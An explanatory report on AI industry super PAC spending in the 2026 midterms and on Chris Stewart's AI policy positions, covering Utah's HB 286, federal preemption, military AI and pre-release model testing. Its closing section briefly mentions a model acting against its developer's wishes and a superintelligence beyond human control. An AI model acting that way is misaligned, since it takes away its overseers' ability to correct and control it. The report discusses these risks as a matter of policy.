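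Ricketts's victory is also weak evidence that the PAC's money worked. Defending Our Values had spent about $250,000 on him by the end of March. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency groups spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. White also notes that a PAC can build a misleadingly impressive record by giving small sums to candidates who are already likely to win.

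As of 1 December, Defending Our Values had made $7.88 million in independent expenditures. Nearly a third went to Maloy and to De La Cruz's primary campaign. The PAC had only $632,871 left at the end of September, which suggests it had done most of its spending before the last month of the campaign. Leading the Future also concentrated on the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

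Leading the Future did no better in close contests, losing all three competitive general-election races it entered. Its most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. It had one success against Stewart's side when it backed Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat who won the Florida seat that Singer wanted. It finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and plans to return in 2028.

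Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future's losses support the first statement, and Carson could point to his Democratic winners to support the second. Neither statement covers Stewart's half of the network. He had to show Republicans that supporting AI safeguards would help them at the polls, and the 2026 results gave them little reason to think so.

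### The charge of a proxy war

Critics see the two networks as a continuation of the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and in 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, White said the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition". She argued that both sides also spend so that each victory warns other politicians what may happen if they take the opposite position.

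The New York primary of June 2026 is the best evidence for this view. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored an AI safety law, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. According to the headline of *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Lasher had told both companies to "get lost".

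The phrase "proxy war" is inexact. Anthropic funds Public First Action as a company, while OpenAI does not donate to political committees. The money on the other side comes from Brockman and from investors, some of whom have stakes in OpenAI. OpenAI's staff are also divided. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google were among the donors to the Public First super PAC.

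Anthropic answers that the policies it supports would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also says that transparency rules should cover only the companies building the most powerful models, so they would not hold back smaller competitors. Both points are reasonable, but a company can still gain from more scrutiny, because rules that match what it already does would cost it less than they would cost a rival that has to change.

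Stewart responds that AI regulation is "an 80/20 issue", citing surveys in which 80 per cent of voters want safeguards even if they slow development. He says the group's "whole purpose" is to press for federal guidance. Broad public support shows that the cause is not Anthropic's alone, but it does little to explain why Anthropic funds it.

Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of Public First Action's money by the end of June, and its July gift raised its share of the announced total to roughly two fifths. No other donor is known to have given nearly as much, but most of the money came from other donors. The group could answer much of the charge by naming them.

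## What Stewart argues about AI

### Faster AI for the armed forces

In June 2025, four months before he took his post at the America First Policy Institute, Stewart argued that the American military was adopting AI too slowly. In *AI can sharpen America’s edge in the Pacific*, published in Roll Call, he wrote that a war with China had seemed theoretical when he resigned from Congress, but nearly everyone there now saw it as a near-term risk. He called AI "a decisive factor in whether we win or lose the next fight".

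Stewart argued for military AI because commanders who once had days to decide now have minutes, and because satellites and public sources produce more information than people can take in. He wanted AI to move supplies across the Pacific faster, predict when equipment would fail and pick out threats from sensor data. Picking out threats is close to choosing targets, but Stewart did not discuss how much of that choice he would leave to a machine.

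He told Congress that spending more on AI software would not be enough. He thought the obstacle was a purchasing system that takes years, and he wanted commanders to be free to try AI in real conditions, improve it and then put it into service. He accepted that this meant "more risk than our Department of Defense typically tolerates", but thought that falling behind China was riskier. That comparison depends on how far China has got, and Stewart gave no evidence for his claim that it had "largely achieved" the speed he wanted for American forces. The note about him below the article listed his committees but not his lobbying firm, most of whose clients have an interest in military spending.

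Competition was still his main theme in October, when the America First Policy Institute launched its AI team. "America cannot afford to fall behind," he said, though he also spoke of protecting families and workers.

### The case for HB 286

Stewart made his fullest case for regulation in February 2026, in an article for Deseret News supporting HB 286. The Utah bill would have required developers of frontier models to plan for serious risks and disclose them. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) and a report in the Daily Herald set out what developers would have had to do:

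- write, publish and carry out plans for public safety and child protection;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments;
- report incidents affecting children in Utah to the state;
- avoid misleading statements about risks;
- respect new protections for employees who act as whistleblowers.

Companies that broke the rules would have faced civil penalties. Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million would have had to publish safety plans, according to an AI-generated summary that the Better Utah Institute posted before its staff had reviewed it. The summary lists weapons attacks and major cyberattacks among the harms those plans had to address.

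Stewart began by comparing AI companies to carmakers, which build in safety features, and drug companies, which run trials and disclose risks. He thought the companies building the most powerful AI should also take reasonable steps to understand and disclose serious dangers. He added that safeguards help innovation, because new products need public trust to succeed.

The comparison supports regulation in general better than it supports a state law, because in the United States national regulators set the safety standards for new cars and decide which new medicines companies may sell. The comparison also supports stronger rules than those in HB 286. A drug company must satisfy the regulator before it sells a medicine, while the Utah bill mainly required disclosure.

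He then argued that trust is "one of America's greatest strategic assets". He wrote that other countries adopt American technology partly because it comes from a system with transparency, accountability and the rule of law, which China's ruling party does not offer. A law that made developers more open would therefore help the United States compete. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* similarly argues that American customers need a reason to trust AI, whereas China's government can order people to use it.

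Stewart based the claim on meetings with allies and adversaries while he was in Congress. He cited no evidence that foreign buyers give much weight to safety disclosures when they could choose on price or performance instead. In the bill's favour, anyone in the world could have read a safety plan that a company published to comply with it.

He acted in Utah because he believed government works better close to the people. He quoted Ronald Reagan's joke about the terror of hearing that the government is here to help, and wrote that "proximity leads to better policy" because state lawmakers live among the families their laws affect.

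Other conservatives accept that principle but still want Washington to regulate AI. In *To beat China on AI, we must block mishmash of state rules* (2025), former Texas land commissioner George P. Bush agreed that local governments know their communities best, but thought AI was too big and fast-moving for a piecemeal approach.

Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that states have the best claim to regulate local problems that affect their residents' health and safety, while Congress has the best claim on interstate commerce and national security. HB 286 covered both kinds of issue. Utah's lawmakers may well understand how chatbots affect children in their own towns, but living in Utah gives them no special insight into whether a model built in California could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

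### The White House and preemption

The White House opposed HB 286 in a one-sentence memo to Utah Republicans, calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Fiefia received no explanation of what that meant, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). A White House official told reporters that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not address the memo.

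The bill stalled, and KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reported that it was dead for now after the legislative session closed on 6 March. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that Fiefia won his state Senate primary in June and planned to keep working on AI in the Senate.

Trump has called for "one Federal Standard" for AI in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Without a single standard, a company that sells AI nationally might have to follow many different laws, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that the cost of complying would be untenable. Supporters of preemption also argue that whatever slows American developers helps their Chinese rivals.

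State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, up from fewer than 200 in 2023, according to PYMNTS. Only 145 became law. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that the state laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. He still considered the worry about overregulation legitimate, because poor early rules can be hard to undo.

Congress refused twice in 2025 to override state AI laws. In May the House passed a ban on enforcing almost any state or local law aimed at AI. Its supporters cut the term from ten years to five and added exceptions, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress then left preemption out of the annual defence bill, despite pressure from Trump.

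Trump responded with an executive order on 11 December (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, and sought to restrict grants to states.

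The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, said the White House had also promised to leave state child-safety laws alone, and accused it of breaking that promise in Utah. The accusation is partly fair. HB 286 combined child protection with rules on catastrophic risk, and the administration rejected the whole bill when it could have objected only to the catastrophic-risk rules and offered to keep the child protections.

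Stewart's public reply was mild. His article supporting HB 286 mentioned neither Trump nor preemption. In June 2026 he told Deseret News that he was "disappointed" by the White House's move to prevent state regulation.

The two organisations he was helping to lead had reacted differently to the December order. Public First Action opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards. The America First Policy Institute applauded the order in a statement by Mahmood (2025), *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*. The institute's fuller position, in *An America First Federal AI Framework*, is closer to Stewart's, though his name is on neither document. The institute supports uniform national rules but asks the administration to challenge only the worst state laws and to spare those on transparency and child safety, including Utah's.

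By July 2026 he was criticising the industry more sharply. He said in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that AI executives had "spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail is an attack on innovation" and that "Republicans know better". He was promoting Public First Action's conservative project, whose advertisements supported members of Congress who had kept preemption out of the defence bill.

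None of this shows that Stewart opposes every form of preemption. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Carson called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington adopts a comprehensive federal approach. Stewart does not appear to have said the same or explained which federal safeguards would be enough.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would override some state AI rules for three years, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The 260-page draft, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, does not mention protecting children, which Obernolte wanted to handle in separate legislation. Stewart does not seem to have taken a public position on the bill.

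His praise for state lawmaking also seems to conflict with his statement that his group's "whole purpose" is to seek guidance from the federal government. He could reconcile the two by supporting state laws until Congress acts. Bullock proposes handling that transition by having a federal law replace state laws only on the subjects it covers. A national transparency rule, for example, would replace state transparency rules but leave other state laws in place.

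But Stewart's February argument would also count against that federal law. If lawmakers far from local communities make worse rules, that is a reason to distrust Congress on AI even when it regulates carefully. He would need a separate reason to support national rules. Given his background, the obvious one is national security. Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, reported in September that Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had also asked Congress for a national framework. Trump was then calling concerns about AI a "HOAX".

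### Project Maven and testing before release

In the June interview, Stewart summed up his aims as "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". He said his concern about AI's risks began with Project Maven.

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on labelled images to pick out objects, such as vehicles and people, for analysts to examine. Google worked on the project, but after its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. Stewart was chairing the House subcommittee on military intelligence when Maven began, so he was well placed to follow it.

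He did not tell Deseret News which risks he had seen. Two of his aims have a plausible link to Maven, because drones film people without their consent and software that mislabels an object could contribute to an attack on the wrong target. The link to protecting children is harder to see. His Roll Call article a year earlier also drew on his committee work, but it did not mention Maven or describe what could go wrong with military AI.

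His stated aims change with the occasion. In a Public First Action press release at the end of June, which Axios quoted, he listed them as protecting children, defending American workers and keeping advanced technology from China. Protecting children is the only aim on both lists. He has said little about which privacy rules he wants or what he would do for workers.

Stewart has been most specific about testing. He told Deseret News that recent executive actions seeking early federal access to new models encouraged him, apparently referring to an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order created a voluntary review process, which the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026) contrasted with the approval that new drugs need. Stewart has not said whether he would make testing compulsory or keep models that fail off the market.

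He returned to the order in *America must put AI to work defending our critical infrastructure*, published in the Washington Examiner on 2 August 2026. He argued that attackers and defenders can both use AI to find weaknesses in computer networks quickly, and that if everyone gets a new model on the same day, defenders have no time to repair the weaknesses it finds. The order allowed developers and the government to choose trusted partners who would receive models before the public. Stewart wanted those partners to include banks, hospitals, electric utilities, and telephone and broadband companies, because federal agencies depend on privately run networks.

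The reasoning is sound as long as attackers don't get an equally capable model first. Each new partner also makes a leak more likely. Stewart addressed that risk by asking for secure testing, protection for sensitive information and close involvement by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps defend these networks. He did not say how long the early period should last, so it is unclear how long he would be willing to delay a public release.

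In its note about Stewart, the Examiner called him a politician, author and businessman but did not mention Skyline Capitol or Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund. His Deseret News author page names both organisations.

Stewart's advice to the Pentagon to accept more risk conflicts with his concern for testing, though less than it seems to. He also wanted commanders to test AI before they put it into service, and neither HB 286 nor the June order would have required developers to wait for government approval. But he argued that the armed forces should move quickly because China would not wait, and supporters of preemption say the same about American companies. He has not explained why the race with China justifies extra risk in military systems but not in commercial ones. Perhaps he thinks that soldiers accept dangers that children using a chatbot do not. Military and commercial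 systems are also hard to separate when the armed forces can buy models from the same developers.

### The polls he cites

Stewart presents AI safeguards as a cause that voters have already settled. He has used three figures, and has not named the pollster for any of them:

| Figure | Sponsor of the poll | What voters supported |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent ("80/20") | Unknown | Government guardrails on AI, even if they slow development |
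| 90 per cent, Utah | Secure AI Project and Encode AI | Safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children |
| 96 per cent, Utah | Unknown, probably the same two groups | The importance of state laws protecting children from AI-related harms |

Both sponsors of the poll that produced the 90 per cent figure campaign for AI safety laws. Public Opinion Strategies conducted it for them in January 2026, according to a Deseret News (2026) report published while HB 286 was before the legislature. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* gives the wording shown in the table and reports that 76 per cent of voters strongly supported the idea.

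That wording makes agreement easy. It combines child protection with critical risks, so a voter who cared about only one could still say yes, and it mentions no downside. In the same poll, a smaller majority, 61 per cent, opposed Trump's order on state AI laws.

National surveys show a similar gap. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, lists a May 2025 poll by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. In that poll, 81 per cent of likely voters agreed that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy. Nearly three in five, including half of Republicans, opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in general. The Institute for Family Studies helped to commission a later YouGov survey. Its *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that voters opposed adding preemption to the defence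 bill by three to one. "80/20" fairly describes support for protecting children, but it overstates agreement on whether Congress should overrule the states.

Another Utah poll, conducted by the Sutherland Institute (2026), a conservative think tank in Salt Lake City, with Y2 Analytics, found that voters broadly support regulating AI. But they gave parents, technology companies and schools more responsibility than government for keeping children safe. Utah Policy's *Utahns embrace AI, parental responsibility and child safety* argues that the two findings are consistent and that lawmakers should begin by trusting parents. Voters who want AI rules may therefore prefer something looser than HB 286.

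### Superintelligence and loss of control

In his articles and interviews, Stewart warns of dangers from hostile governments, hackers and companies that release products without enough care. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or about humans losing control of AI. His call to test models for "potential threats" could include a model that acts against its developer's wishes, but he has not said that it does.

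Sacks has been more explicit, although he led the White House's effort to limit state regulation. A Deseret News opinion article supporting HB 286 quotes him as acknowledging "a nonzero risk of AI growing into a superintelligence that's beyond our control".
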